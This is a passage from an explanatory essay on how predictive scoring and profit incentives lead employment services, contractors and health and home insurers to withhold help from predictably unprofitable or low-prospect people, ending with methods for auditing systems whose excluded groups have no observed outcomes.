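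Allhutter and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If group C gets less support, its members find fewer jobs, and the updated model then predicts poor prospects for people like them. The argument is plausible, and the AMS planned to keep updating the model with new data. But the effect would have been small if the AMS was right that the withheld programs did little for group C. Nobody measured this loop, because the system never got beyond a pilot.

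### The court cases

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a few months before advisers would have had to start using it. The authority argued that no law clearly authorized this kind of profiling and that the system broke Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The AMS replied that its advisers made the final decisions.

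The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS in December 2020. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that ruling and sent the case back to the lower court. Earlier that month, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's top court had held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in what happens next. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) examine what that judgment means for the Austrian system.

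On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS again. According to PPC Land, it found that advisers had real power to depart from the score, always interviewed the job seeker first, and were trained in factors the model ignored, such as debt and housing. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

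The AMS did not bring the system back after winning the case. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had forced the AMS to delete its work in 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. AMS head Johannes Kopf said that too much time had passed to revive the project. The ruling settles whether the advisers' role was large enough under data protection law, but not whether people with poor prospects should get less training, a question that would be just as important if advisers made every decision without a computer.

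### Paying contractors for placements

Governments can create the same priorities without any model by paying contractors for each person who finds a job. Suppose the contractor running the coaching program earns $4,000 per job, and a coach costs $600 per client. Ben has an 85% chance of finding work by himself, so signing him up is worth $3,400 on average before the contractor does anything, compared with $200 for Carla. A contractor that can choose its clients will want people like Ben, and choosing them is known as *creaming*.

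Once people have signed up, coaching a client costs the contractor $600. With a $4,000 fee, this is profitable only if it raises the client's chance of a job by more than 15 percentage points, because 15% of $4,000 is $600. Only Dev's chances would rise that much. The contractor leaves Ben to find a job alone and collects the fee, and it does as little as possible for Ana and Carla, which is known as *parking*. Coaching Carla would be profitable if the fee for her were above $6,000, and coaching Ana would be profitable if the fee for her were above $12,000.

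The main US training program for disadvantaged workers in the 1980s and 1990s, under the Job Training Partnership Act, rewarded local centers when their trainees did well soon after leaving. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that centers responded to these incentives. But the short-term results that earned rewards were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the program's long-term effects. The paper also found that creaming, or choosing the applicants most likely to succeed, caused only small gains or losses in overall efficiency. If people's chances of success are only weakly related to how much the program helps them, choosing those most likely to succeed produces about the same total benefit as choosing at random.

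Choosing applicants by their prospects can hurt those a center turns away even when it has little effect on efficiency. If two people would gain equally from a course and the center always gives the place to the one with better prospects, the total gain is unchanged, but the other person never gets help.

Staff don't always follow the incentives. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) found that caseworkers at a training center in Corpus Christi, Texas, tended to favor applicants with poor job prospects because they wanted to help the worst-off, even though this made the center's results look worse.

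Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch contractors in the early 2000s, when the government went from basing part of their pay on job placements to basing all of it on placements. They found that contractors engaged in creaming (favoring clients who were easier to place) and other gaming, but this had little effect on placement rates. The new contracts appeared to increase placements among people who were easier to employ, though their jobs did not last longer.

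Britain's Work Programme, which started in 2011, tried to prevent the problem by offering contractors higher maximum fees for groups that were expected to need more help. It grouped participants mainly by the benefit they received. Contractors were largely free to decide what help to give. The National Audit Office reported in 2014 that they were spending less than half as much per person on the hardest-to-help groups as they had planned when they bid for the work. Carter and Whitworth (2015) concluded that creaming (favoring the people who are easiest to get into work) and parking (neglecting the hardest) were widespread despite the higher fees.

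These findings show that the fees did not secure the planned effort, but not how many people would have found jobs with more help. One weakness of the design is that people on the same benefit can have very different prospects. If Ana and Carla belong to the same group and the fee is $8,000, the contractor will coach Carla and park Ana. Any fee high enough to cover Ana overpays for everyone else in the group, including people who would have found a job anyway. Minimum service levels for everyone avoid this trade-off but have other drawbacks.

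### Whether scarce help should go where it works

The best defense of giving some people less help is that help is scarce, and a program place given to someone it doesn't help could have greatly helped someone else. The student-aid trials by Athey and colleagues support this, since reminders did little for the students least likely to file for aid.

Businesses make a similar mistake when they try to keep customers. They commonly send offers to the customers they predict are most likely to leave, but some of these people may have already decided to go, which makes them poor targets. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this practice in two field experiments and found that the customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the ones an offer would persuade to stay. Choosing customers by their estimated response to the offer retained significantly more of them.

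A business can value each retained customer by the money they bring in, but a public service also has to consider how badly off people are. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the key assumption of the care management programs is that patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. If that is true, ranking by need and ranking by uplift produce the same list, and the programs don't have to choose between them. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the score measured need badly, which is a separate problem from whether this assumption holds.

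In *Targeting Impact Versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied the conflict between helping the poorest people and helping those who would benefit most. They used a randomized trial of large cash grants to poor households in Kenya to predict how poor each household would be without a grant and how much a grant would improve its situation, then compared ways of choosing recipients. Choosing only by deprivation was generally not the best policy, even for a planner who strongly preferred to help the poorest.

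A planner who gives extra weight to poorer households should sometimes help a richer one if it would gain much more. Suppose one household is half as rich as another, and the planner values an extra dollar for it twice as much. If a grant would eventually raise the poorer household's yearly spending by $100 and the richer one's by $300, the planner should choose the richer one, because $300 is more than twice $100. If the richer household would gain only $150, the planner should choose the poorer one.

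The result doesn't justify ranking people by likely success. The households in Kenya that gained the most were not simply the ones that would have done best anyway, and the same is true of Dev and Carla. A service that relies on this argument needs good estimates of uplift. If it cuts off people with poor prospects because "programs don't work for them", it may only have tried the wrong programs, as can happen with canvassing scripts.

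There are also times when finding the worst-off is a reasonable goal in itself, such as when a caseworker must meet people before anyone can tell what would help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask whether an agency with this goal should buy a better model or see more people. They measure success by the share of the worst-off whom the agency screens. If outcomes and predictions follow a bell curve, that share is

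V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β.

Here β is the share of the population that counts as worst-off, α is the share the agency can screen, and ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a cutoff on the bell curve, and Φ₂ gives the chance that someone is below both cutoffs, meaning they are among the worst-off and the agency screens them. R², the square of ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains.

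Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population and can screen 20% of it, using a model that explains 25% of the variation. It will find about 44% of them. A model that explained 45% of the variation would raise that to about 54%, while screening twice as many people with the original model would raise it to about 69%. The extra screening therefore adds about 2.4 times as much as the better model, so it is better value if it costs less than 2.4 times as much.

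Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, across a wide range of conditions, a small increase in screening capacity helps at least as much as an equally small improvement in prediction. This includes systems that explain about 20% of the variation, a level the researchers describe as typical of current systems. Better prediction matters most when a model explains almost nothing, or when it is already nearly perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find. Data on hundreds of thousands of German job seekers gave similar results, and larger expansions of capacity had an even greater advantage.

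The measure assumes that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm, and it doesn't count whether the help works. An agency that could afford to screen everyone would score 100% even if it had nothing useful to offer them.

A service can also consider both need and uplift. Achterhold and colleagues cite Körtner and Bach (2023), who show how an employment service can assign job seekers to the programs that help them most while accounting for who faces the highest risk of unemployment. In the coaching example, a service could give one coach to Dev, who gains the most, and the other to Carla, who is the sickest and gains the second most. Ana, whose past costs are the highest, would not get a coach.

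## Insurers and the customers they correctly predict will lose money

A health insurer that expects to lose money on a patient with multiple sclerosis is often right. The disease is expensive to treat and lasts for life, and the insurer has years of bills from similar patients, so enrolling more of them to test the prediction would only confirm it. The problem for the patient is that the insurer aims for profit, while the purpose of health insurance is to pay for care when people fall ill. Predicted cost is the right measure for an insurer seeking profit, although it is a poor proxy for illness when hospitals use it to choose patients for extra help.

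The law often forbids insurers from openly acting on such a prediction. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 (ACA) set up exchanges, marketplaces for Americans who buy their own health insurance. Insurers there must accept every applicant and can't charge people more for being ill, so an insurer that wants to avoid certain customers has to make its plan unattractive to them.

### What a member is worth after the transfer

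Governments try to remove the motive through risk adjustment, which moves money from insurers with healthier members to insurers with sicker ones. The insurer's expected profit on a member is then

profit = premium + risk-adjustment transfer − expected cost.

Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2017), in *Screening in Contract Design*, examined how well this works on the exchanges. A journal published a revised version of the paper in 2019. In its online appendix, Geruso and colleagues give the transfer for one member as

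(r / r̄ − 1) × p̄,

where r is the member's risk score, r̄ is the average score in the market and p̄ is the average premium. The score depends on age, sex and diagnoses. A member with an average score brings no transfer, and the insurer pays money in for anyone below the average.

Suppose the average premium is $6,000 and the average score is 1. Two members with the same disease get the same score, but one has a severe case that the diagnosis doesn't show.

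| Invented member | Risk score | Premium | Transfer | Expected cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.5 | $6,000 | −$3,000 | $2,700 | $300 |
| Ill, mild case | 4 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $22,000 | $2,000 |
| Ill, severe case | 4 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 | −$6,000 |

The insurer would like to keep the member with the mild case and lose the one with the severe case. It can't refuse either, but if only severe cases need a certain drug, it can cover that drug badly.

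### Patients for whom the formula pays too little

To find such patients, Geruso and colleagues took the medical bills of 11.7 million Americans who had commercial insurance outside the exchanges in 2012 and 2013. Bills from the exchanges could have misled them, because if plans there already covered a drug badly, its users would have avoided those plans or bought less of the drug. They used the regulator's published formulas to calculate what an exchange insurer would have received for each person, including money from reinsurance, a temporary program that paid part of very large bills. They then grouped people by which of 220 classes of drug they took, and compared each group's average revenue with its average cost.

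The payments worked for most drug classes. People who took vasodilators for angina cost an average of $24,129 a year but brought in only $4,200 in premiums. Risk adjustment added $17,878 and reinsurance another $3,680, which turned the loss into a small profit. A minority of people remained "predictably unprofitable", and the formulas overpaid for some others.

| Drug class | What its most used drug treats | Average yearly cost | Average revenue | Profit or loss |
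|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonadotropins | Infertility in women | $21,848 | $6,522 | −$15,326 |
| Biological response modifiers | Multiple sclerosis | $61,245 | $47,268 | −$13,977 |
| Opiate antagonists | Substance abuse disorders | $23,639 | $17,662 | −$5,977 |
| Vitamin A derivatives | Severe acne | $7,472 | $3,044 | −$4,428 |
| Vasodilators | Angina | $24,129 | $25,758 | $1,629 |
| Antiarrhythmics | Irregular heartbeat | $26,519 | $34,461 | $7,942 |
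| Digestants | Pancreatic disease, cystic fibrosis | $44,621 | $56,971 | $12,350 |

An insurer therefore has no general reason to avoid expensive patients. It loses money on people with severe acne, while people who take digestants, who cost six times as much, are among its most profitable members. The formula gave no credit for infertility, which explains two of the ten least profitable classes.

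Geruso and colleagues then checked whether plans covered the unprofitable classes worse. Each plan has a formulary, a list of drugs and the terms on which it pays for them. They compared the 2015 formularies of 501 exchange plans, with 10.2 million members, and about 3,200 employer plans, with 47 million. They counted a drug as restricted if the plan left it off the list, refused to cover it, or put it on the "specialty" tier, where patients often pay a percentage of the price. They also counted drugs for which patients needed the insurer's permission or had to try something else first.

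The employer plans show what insurance looks like without this motive. The employers in the sample pay their workers' medical bills themselves, receive no exchange transfers, and can't easily get rid of an expensive worker by covering a drug badly. They have as much reason as exchange insurers to restrict a drug class that has cheap substitutes or doubtful benefits.

Exchange plans restricted 53% of the drugs in a class near the profitable end of the range (the 90th percentile) and 76% in a class near the unprofitable end (the 10th). In employer plans, the shares were 43% and 45%.

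The paper's main estimate uses all the classes at once:

Y = β × S × E + class effect + plan effect + error.

Y is the share of a class's drugs that a plan restricts, S is the strength of the incentive to avoid people who take those drugs, and E is 1 for exchange plans and 0 for employer plans. The class effect accounts for drug classes that are hard to get under any plan, and the plan effect accounts for how restrictive a plan is overall. Exchange plans restricted an extra 4.6% of a class's drugs for each standard deviation of S. The effect was largest in the 5% of classes that insurers had most reason to avoid, where restriction was about 30 percentage points higher. For an expensive drug, a restriction can mean that a patient pays over $1,000 a month instead of around $100.

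Saving money on drugs was probably not the plans' reason for restricting coverage, or at least not their only reason. Drugs from the class that identified a patient made up 6% of that patient's total costs on average, so covering them badly saves little unless it keeps the patient from enrolling. The pattern also held for the cheapest quarter of drugs in each class, for classes with no generic versions, and when comparing exchange and employer plans that used the same company to negotiate prices and design the formulary. Restrictions were heavier on the most popular drugs in a class, which patients would be most likely to look up before choosing a plan.

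### How one plan's poor cover affects the others

The incentive can spread from insurer to insurer. Suppose three insurers each have 10,000 members, including 100 severe cases who each lose their insurer $6,000. That costs each insurer $600,000, or $60 per member. Two of the insurers move the drug for severe cases to the specialty tier, and 60 severe cases leave each of them for the third, which still covers the drug well. The third insurer now has 220 severe cases and loses about $1.3 million on them, or $130 per member.

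The insurer can raise everyone's premium by $70, which will send some healthy members to its cheaper rivals, or it can restrict the drug too. If it restricts the drug, the 300 patients have no better insurer to switch to and may spread out evenly again. Each insurer would then have about 100 severe cases, as at the start, but all the patients would have worse coverage. Each insurer would save only what its patients now pay toward their own drugs.

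Geruso and colleagues model the incentive by splitting the effect of better cover on enrollment into two parts. Better cover attracts more members, who each bring in the average profit, and it changes the mix of members, which can raise or lower profit. When the change in mix doesn't affect profit, an insurer weighs protection against the extra spending that generous insurance encourages, much as a public planner would. When the change in mix lowers profit, the insurer offers too little cover, even if patients value the cover at more than it costs.

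The study measures the incentive and the resulting formularies at only one point in time, and the researchers had no data linking patients' illnesses to the plans they chose. They cite studies of Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people, in which drug cover did influence people's choice of plan. Each link in the loop therefore has some support, but nobody in this research observed the full sequence, in which patients move to a generous plan, the plan loses money and its cover then gets worse. If every plan already restricts a drug, there may be no switching left to observe.

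Healthy people lose from this too. Someone without multiple sclerosis can't buy a plan that would cover the drugs for it well, so they are less protected against the cost of treatment if they develop the disease.

### Repairing the payments

A regulator can limit the restrictions directly, but insurers can replace any one of them in many ways. The ACA already required plans to cover at least one drug in each class, but it didn't specify the tier. If a regulator limits what patients pay, a plan can require prior authorization, and if the regulator limits that too, the plan can require patients to use an inconvenient mail-order pharmacy. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* lists other methods, such as excluding from the network the doctors whom people with a certain condition prefer.

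Correcting the payment removes the reason to use any of these methods. In the invented example, the insurer would break even on users of the drug for severe cases if it received an extra $6,000 for each of them. Geruso and colleagues suggest adding some drug information to the risk score, and the US government began doing so in 2018. Their results from 2015 therefore don't measure how large the problem is on the exchanges today.

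A more detailed formula also gives insurers more to manipulate. They already have a reason to record as many diagnoses as possible, and basing payments on drug use could encourage unnecessary prescriptions. Prescriptions may be harder to fake than diagnoses, since a patient has to collect the drug, while a diagnosis needs only paperwork.

Some groups don't show up in insurers' records, such as people who feel unwell but have no matching diagnosis. *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* considers a way to help them. Ordinary regression picks the payment weights that best fit everyone's costs. Constrained regression adds a condition, for example that average payments must equal average costs for people who report poor health in a survey. Meeting the condition makes payments fit other people's costs somewhat less well, so the method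 can create new groups for whom insurers are overpaid or underpaid.

Reinsurance instead pays part of a bill after it arrives. The exchanges' reinsurance program ended after 2016. Geruso and colleagues simulated its removal and found that the average share of restricted drugs would rise by only about 2.5 percentage points, but by at least 15 points and perhaps 45 in the worst-affected 1% of drug classes. However, reinsurance also gives insurers less reason to control large bills.

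### When a premium spiral starts and what stops it

Insurers can also lose their healthy customers. *Adverse selection* means that people who expect high costs are more likely to buy insurance, or to buy more generous coverage. If everyone pays the same premium, this can start a premium spiral, in which healthy people leave, the average cost of covering those who remain goes up, and the insurer raises the premium, which drives out more people.

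In a hypothetical market, five people have expected medical costs of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Each would pay up to $600 more than their expected cost for the security of being insured, and the insurer charges each member the average expected cost of all its members.

| Year | Members' expected costs | Premium | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 to $5,000 | $3,000 | The two cheapest |
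| 2 | $3,000 to $5,000 | $4,000 | The person who costs $3,000 |
| 3 | $4,000 and $5,000 | $4,500 | Nobody |

The spiral stops in the third year because the person who costs $4,000 would pay up to $4,600. If people valued the security at $1,600 instead, only the cheapest person would leave. A subsidy of $1,500 each would also keep all five insured, since even the healthiest would then accept a premium of up to $3,100. So a spiral requires both a mixture of healthy and sick people and members who value insurance little beyond their expected bills and bear the full increase in price.

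In the 1990s, Harvard University began contributing the same amount toward every health plan, so staff who chose the most generous one had to pay its whole extra price. Cutler and Reber (1998) found that younger and healthier employees switched to cheaper plans and the generous plan's premium rose. Harvard dropped the plan within three years. This spiral eliminated a type of cover without leaving people uninsured, because staff still had other insurance. Competition between the plans also lowered premiums, and Cutler and Reber estimated that this saved more than the loss from adverse selection.

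Equal premiums alone don't always cause coverage to collapse. New York required insurers to charge small employers the same price regardless of their workers' health, and Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002) found no such collapse. They did find a shift toward health maintenance organizations, which restrict members' choice of doctors and tend to be less attractive to sick people.

Massachusetts reversed the spiral when it began penalizing people without insurance. Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015) found that healthier people joined the individual market, average costs there fell by about 9%, and premiums fell by about 23%.

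The ACA relies more on subsidies. These cap what eligible people pay for a standard plan at a share of their income, so the government pays most of any premium increase. Congress made the subsidies more generous during the pandemic, but that increase expired at the end of 2025. KFF, a health policy research group, reports that enrollment in the individual market fell 18%, from 25.2 million in June 2025 to 20.5 million in June 2026. Premiums are rising again for 2027. *Centene, Oscar, UnitedHealthcare sidle into some new counties in 2027 ACA plans* (Parduhn, 2026) describes insurers leaving the exchanges in large numbers, although some are also entering new counties.

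This may be the start of a spiral. But losing a subsidy makes both healthy and sick people leave, and rising medical prices can raise premiums even if the mix of members stays the same. To show a spiral, researchers would need to find that the people who left were healthier than those who stayed, and that this difference explains part of the next premium increase. The remaining subsidies make a complete collapse less likely, because many low-income members won't have to pay most of the increase.

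### Leaving whole markets

An insurer can also stop selling a plan or leave a county. This has become common in Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover people who would otherwise use the public Medicare program. *United, Humana Medicare Advantage plan cuts expected to hit 1M Americans* (Blake, 2026) reports an official forecast that Medicare Advantage will have about 34 million members in 2027, or 47.4% of everyone on Medicare.

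According to KFF's *More Than 4 Million Medicare Beneficiaries Will Have Their Medicare Advantage* (2026), 3.1 million members of Medicare Advantage drug plans will lose their plan at the end of 2026. Another 1.4 million are in plans that their insurer is merging into other plans. In November, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Plan Availability Varies Widely by County for 2027* (2026) reported that some major insurers are leaving many more counties than they are entering.

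The commentary *Disruptions in Medicare Advantage Coverage in 2026* discusses a study by Meiselbach and colleagues (2026), who matched enrollment records with each year's plan closures. Between 2018 and 2024, an average of 1% of members a year had to leave their plan. The share rose to 6.9% in 2025 and about 10% in 2026. In Vermont, it was 92% in 2026.

Few of these people are left without a private plan to choose. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 insurers exiting Medicare Advantage markets* (2026) cites a KFF finding that nearly all those who had to switch for 2026 had at least one other Medicare Advantage option, and everyone can return to public Medicare. The average person will have 28 plans with drug cover to choose from in 2027, according to KFF's *The Average Medicare Beneficiary has 28 Medicare Advantage Prescription Drug Plan Options* (2026), down from 36 in 2024, according to KFF's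 *Most Medicare Beneficiaries Affected by Plan Terminations in 2025* (2026). People are more likely to be harmed by losing a doctor or a benefit that the other plans don't include.

Insurers mostly blame costs and government payments. When UnitedHealth announced that it would leave 109 counties in 2026, affecting 180,000 members, one of its executives told Reuters (2025) that the reasons were federal funding cuts, rising costs and members' greater use of care. The government then raised average payment rates for 2027 by 2.48%. Becker's Hospital Review reports that more than 100 industry and provider groups had called the increase too low to prevent the loss of more plans. A "cut" for 2027 therefore means a payment increase smaller than the rise in costs that insurers report.

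Humana is ending Medicare Advantage plans that have about 600,000 members. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the company as saying it is doing this to "drive the intended margin expansion". Brooks Conway, an actuary, explains in Fortune's *UnitedHealthcare and Humana are ending Medicare Advantage plans for nearly 1 million* (2026) that an insurer that ends a plan wants either to lose the plan's members or to move them into another plan, usually a leaner and more profitable one.

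Low payments and selection by profitability should leave different traces. If payments fall behind costs for everyone in a county, an insurer may leave altogether, dropping healthy and sick members alike. If it is selecting, it will close some plans and keep or open others nearby. There are signs of both:

| What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Forced moves jumped in 2025 after years near 1% | A new squeeze on payments or costs, since insurers had reasons to select members all along |
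| The national number of plans barely changed for 2027, from 5,553 to 5,532 | Insurers are replacing many plans, not just retreating |
| Closures hit plans with looser networks harder | Either selection or trouble controlling costs, since such plans suit people who see many specialists |
| Insurers expanded plans for people with special needs | Insurers will seek out costly members if the payment is high enough |

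*Here's how much insurers are cutting Medicare Advantage plans for 2027* (Parduhn, 2026) gives the plan totals, and *Medicare Advantage Plans Continue Market Overhauls In 2026* (Berger, Hassing and colleagues) reports the growth in special-needs plans. That growth fits the pattern on the exchanges, where insurers avoided people for being unprofitable rather than for being expensive.

The two explanations also overlap. Between 2024 and 2026 the government phased in a new risk-adjustment formula for Medicare Advantage that no longer pays extra for some diagnoses. This cut insurers' payments more for some members than for others, so it also changed which members were profitable to insure. Most plausibly, insurers closed so many plans at once because their finances had tightened, and chose which ones to close based on expected profit.

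The evidence shows that insurers left, but not that their exits created a feedback loop. A loop could exist because members of a closed plan need other coverage, and if they are unprofitable, they could lead their next insurer to leave too. KFF's *Medicare Advantage 2026 Spotlight* found that there was often little overlap between the counties that different insurers were leaving. This is evidence against a simple chain reaction within one year, but not against one that takes several years. A better test would be whether the remaining insurers' losses and exits later increased more in counties that lost a large insurer in 2025 than in similar counties that didn't.

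### Homes that insurers expect to burn or flood

Home insurers get no transfer for taking on a risky house, so their expected profit is the premium minus the expected cost. They can usually decline to renew a policy, but many US states limit what they may charge. If the highest legal premium is $4,000 a year and the insurer expects to pay out $5,000, it will want to drop the policy even if the owner would pay $5,500.

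The US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office reported in January 2025 that, from 2018 to 2022, insurers refused to renew policies about 80% more often in the fifth of ZIP codes with the highest climate risk than in the fifth with the lowest. Property owners whom private insurers refuse can often turn to a last-resort plan. California's plan, the FAIR Plan, had more than 600,000 policies by mid-2025, about two and a half times as many as in 2021, and insured roughly $650 billion of property.

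Refusing to insure a house doesn't make it more likely to burn, so the insurer's prediction isn't self-fulfilling, unlike some predictions that lead doctors to withhold treatment. But refusals could create a feedback loop through the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the plan ran short of money and collected $1 billion from the state's private insurers, in proportion to their market shares. An insurer that expects more such bills can reduce its share by insuring fewer homes, and the owners it drops may join the plan and make the next bill larger. Insurers therefore have a reason to leave, but the plan's growth doesn't show how many left for that reason, because fire losses and price limits could explain the same growth.

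An exodus of insurers can reverse, as it did in Florida. Citizens, the state's insurer of last resort, had about 1.4 million policies at its peak in 2023 and fewer than 800,000 by the autumn of 2025. Private insurers took over many of those policies after premiums rose steeply and the state made it harder to sue insurers. California is letting insurers use forward-looking catastrophe models to set higher prices if they commit to covering more homes in risky areas.

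### Whether people should pay for their own risk

Actuaries have a good argument for letting premiums follow expected cost. No customer is then predictably unprofitable, so insurers have no reason to avoid anyone, and healthy or otherwise low-risk people have no reason to leave. A family that would pay $5,000 a year to insure a house in a canyon and $1,000 in town can also consider the difference before buying, and a discount for a fireproof roof gives it a reason to install one. If the price is the same everywhere, people in safer and sometimes poorer places help pay for building in dangerous ones.

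The argument is much weaker for illness. People can't move away from multiple sclerosis, and a premium that matched the average cost of patients who take drugs for it would be about $61,000 a year. Such pricing would also make insurance much less useful to people who are healthy now, because a one-year policy protects them against that year's bills but not against the premium they would face after a diagnosis. Using data from a large employer, Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) estimated that the risk of a higher premium after falling ill would harm people much more than the adverse selection that comes with equal premiums.

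Risk adjustment keeps much of the actuaries' logic by paying the insurer more for a sick member, while the member pays the same as everyone else. It depends on a payment formula accurate enough to cover what sick members cost, and the exchange plans' formularies show how quickly insurers can find the patients for whom it pays too little.

I think the case for risk-based home insurance prices is strong for people deciding where to build or buy, and weaker for owners who bought decades ago, when the risk looked lower. A state could let insurers charge the full risk-based price on new construction and give existing owners on low incomes a grant toward premiums or a safer roof. Paying for the grant with public funds would keep the cost visible, whereas a cap on premiums puts the cost on insurers, who can leave the state.

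## How to audit a system that has no outcomes for those it excludes

A lender that has never lent to a group has no repayment records to check its low prediction against, unlike an insurer that avoids people with multiple sclerosis, which can check its forecast against years of bills. An auditor who doubts the lender's prediction therefore has to find evidence somewhere else.

Let Y be a person's outcome if served, X the features on file, and s the share of people with those features whom the optimizer serves. The average outcome for everyone with features X is then

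E[Y | X] = s × E[Y | X, served] + (1 − s) × E[Y | X, not served].

The optimizer's records contain the share of people it accepted and their average outcome, but not the average outcome of the people it excluded. Accuracy calculated from these records also leaves out the excluded people, which is how a simulated lender that rejected an entire group could have a higher AUC on its own records than on a representative sample.

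The simplest way to estimate the missing outcomes is to assume that accepted and excluded people with the same features X would have the same average outcome. Statisticians call such outcomes *missing at random* given X. The auditor can then reweight the records. If the service accepted one in five people with certain features, each accepted person counts as five.

This fails if the decision-makers knew something that isn't in the file. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the problem for models that predict neurological recovery. Doctors' expectations affect treatment, and treatment determines whether anyone observes a recovery. The doctors may also rely on unrecorded bedside impressions. Reweighting is also impossible when s is zero, because there is nobody to reweight. *Learning under selective labels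 in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records include everything the decision-makers saw.

### Logging who goes without

The weakest audit needs no outcomes at all. A coverage log lists everyone who is eligible for a service and the date when the service last reached them. The auditor sorts people by their features and looks for groups that every version of the model has passed over. Here is an invented log for an employment office:

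| Job seekers | Eligible | Got training in the past year | Months since the last training place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, city | 6,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Under 50, rural | 2,500 | 375 | 0 |
| 50 or over, city | 1,200 | 60 | 1 |
| 50 or over, rural | 300 | 0 | 26 |

A report by age alone would show that 4% of older people got training, and a report by location alone would show that 13% of rural people did. Only a report that combines age and location would show that older rural people have had no training for over two years.

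The log depends on a complete list of eligible people. If the office counts only those who applied, it will miss anyone who has given up, so the auditor should compare the list with an outside source such as a census. The log shows that any accuracy figure for older rural job seekers is a guess, but even a perfect log can't show whether training would help them.

### Putting limits on the missing outcomes

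An auditor can also calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 540 of those borrowers repay. Nobody knows whether the other 400 would have repaid. If none of them would have, the repayment rate for all applicants would be 54%, and the lender would have made the correct decision on 94% of applications. If all of them would have, the repayment rate would be 94%, and the share of correct decisions would be 54%.

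Economists call this *partial identification*. It requires no assumption about why the lender rejected people, but the range is as wide as the share of applicants rejected, however many apply. To narrow it, the auditor has to make an assumption, such as that rejected applicants would repay no more often than approved ones. At most 360 of the 400 would then have repaid, which lowers the upper limit on the repayment rate to 90%.

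Limits this wide rarely show how good a rule is, but they can sometimes show whether another rule is better. Suppose a new scoring model rejects everyone with certain features. Loan officers previously lent to 70 out of 100 such people, and 60 repaid. The model does best if the other 30 would all have defaulted. Even then, rejecting everyone would be right 40 times and accepting everyone 60 times, so accepting them is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

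Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, turn this reasoning into a general test for yes-or-no outcomes and two groups of people. The auditor assumes the current rule was right about everyone whose outcome is missing. They prove that if another rule still makes fewer mistakes for both groups, and its acceptance rates for the two groups are no further apart than under the current rule, then it is better whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to construct the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy for both groups. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing which group a person belongs to.

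This matters in US employment law, where a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests. The October 2026 draft contains the theory, and the researchers are still working on software and applications to real data.

The test needs a lot of outcome data. If the loan officers had lent to only 40 of the 100 people and 38 had repaid, the case most favorable to the model would count the 60 people without loans as defaults, for a total of 62. The test then couldn't show that the model was wrong to reject everyone, even though 95% of the observed borrowers repaid. It also requires some good and some bad outcomes for every type of person, so it can't be used at all for censored groups.

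### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some decision-makers are often stricter than others. If they get similar cases, the lenient ones accept some people the strict ones would have excluded, and an auditor can see the outcomes for those people. Courts are well suited to this comparison because many assign cases to judges more or less at random.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called *contraction*, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 270 miss court or are arrested again. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 168 do. The auditor starts with the lenient judge's 900 and has an algorithm detain the 200 it rates riskiest. If 115 of those 200 were among the 270, then 155 of the remaining 700 missed court or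 were arrested again, so the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of comparison to bail decisions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and says the comparison showed that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending.

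Contraction has a serious weakness as a way to audit exclusion. It can test only rules at least as strict as the most lenient judge, and it treats everyone that judge detained as still detained, so it can't show that any of them should have been released.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, handle the missing outcomes by extrapolating. Suppose judges who release 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 26%, 28%, 30% and 32% among those they release. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 34% for all defendants.

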